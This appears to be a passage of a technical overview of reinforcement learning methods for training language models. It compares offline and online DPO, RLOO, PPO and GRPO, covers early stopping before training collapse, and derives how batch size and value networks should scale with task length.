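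If generation is slow, developers can use offline DPO, which avoids generation during training, or semi-online DPO, which reduces the waiting. They can also apply policy gradients to old responses. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, using RLOO to train code models on 8,321 existing Python submissions with recorded test results. Ten passes over the data took between 35 minutes and 6.4 hours on one GPU. On MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, the success rate rose by 48% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 15% for one with 7 billion.

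In these runs, the smallest model peaked after four passes and solved no problems by the seventh. The log-probabilities of the training text became much more variable before such collapses, so Anand and colleagues recommend watching that variance and stopping early.

If the data has poor coverage of good responses, a developer needs new ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends PPO in this case, although its training cost is 4 to 8 times that of DPO. Online DPO and GRPO also generate new responses and use less memory than PPO. All three methods depend on the policy sometimes producing a good response. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, the developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and an exploration bonus becomes more attractive than a larger batch. The reward model must also score the good response highly, which may require new human labels.

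**Long sequential tasks.** Methods without a value network need larger batches as tasks get longer. Wei and colleagues derive a limit on the noise for tasks with a total reward between 0 and 1. The REINFORCE gradient multiplies this reward by a sum of $H$ terms, one for each action. Each term averages zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the mean squared size of each term is at most $C$, the variance of the gradient is at most $CH$. As long as the true gradient does not shrink, increasing the batch size in proportion to $H$ keeps the relative noise under the same limit.

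Their measurements agree with this. For a simulated runner, GRPO's noise increased from 144 to 4,032 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 200. In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, GRPO outperformed PPO at every batch size when there were 5 actions. With 200 actions, it needed 65,536 attempts per batch to outperform the version of PPO that relied most on its value network.

A value network is therefore most useful for long tasks with small batches. A fixed $\lambda$ below 1 gives the final reward almost no weight for early actions, so Wei and colleagues use $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. This gives the final reward a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first action, whatever the task length. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the weight is 0.51.

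If even small batches take too long to collect, offline DPO on whole attempts is an alternative. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent this way on about 21,000 pairs, pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst. DPO still cannot separate skill from luck, such as a search that happens to return a useful page.
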